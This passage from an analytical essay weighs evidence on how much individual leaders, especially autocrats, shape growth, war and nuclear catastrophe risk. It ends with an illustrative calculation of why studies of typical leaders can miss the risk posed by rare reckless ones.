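The data on growth count against the idea that leaders are strictly interchangeable, since replacing one after a heart attack can make a lasting difference. But Jones and Olken found this difference mainly in autocracies, and Weeks found that a dictator's colleagues affect how aggressive the country is. Institutions seem to determine how much a leader's character matters. That fits Cremer and Kemp's argument much better than it does the idea that history is the work of a few great men and villains.

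The history of nuclear weapons gives less support to the view that strongmen are the main danger. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) developed the bomb under elected governments. Two personalist rulers, Iraq's Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, tried and failed. Without such rulers, the world would have had fewer nuclear programmes, but still large arsenals and people with the power to use them.

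### What growth and ordinary wars reveal about catastrophes

The 1.5-point effect on growth might understate how much leaders matter to the risk of catastrophe. Economic growth depends on millions of people, so even a powerful ruler changes it slowly and indirectly, while a nuclear launch can depend on one person's decision within a few minutes.

Jones and Olken's result for democracies is also a poor guide to nuclear weapons. Democratic leaders may have little effect on growth because they share control of the economy with legislatures, courts and central banks. But an American president, who needs Congress to pass a budget, can launch a nuclear missile without anyone's consent. The nine autocrats who ruled without parties may be a better comparison for that decision. What matters most is who can block the particular decision, which a country's overall rating for democracy does not measure.

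However, some situations are so dangerous that very different people make the same choice. Stalin and Mao both had nuclear weapons for years and never used them, although Althaus and Baumann treat them as two of the clearest examples of malevolence. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them, especially since the United States had many more weapons. Their restraint is somewhat reassuring about leaders who are cruel but calculating, but less so about leaders who misjudge the other side's response or do not consider it.

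Studies of typical leaders can also miss a danger that comes from a few unusual ones. Suppose that 99 out of 100 leaders with nuclear weapons have a 0.01% chance each year of starting a nuclear war, and the other has a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show what a study could detect. The one reckless leader accounts for 5/(5 + 0.99), or about 83%, of the total risk. Now suppose that researchers choose 57 such leaders at random and follow each for five years. A reckless leader has about a 23% chance of starting a war in that time. The chance that the researchers would see even one war started by a reckless leader is

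1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.23)^57 ≈ 12%.

They would probably see no nuclear wars and might conclude that leaders make no difference, even though replacing the one reckless leader with a typical one would remove most of the risk. Identifying that leader in advance would be difficult, given that Easterly and Pennings could not identify most leaders' effects even on economic growth, which governments measure every year.
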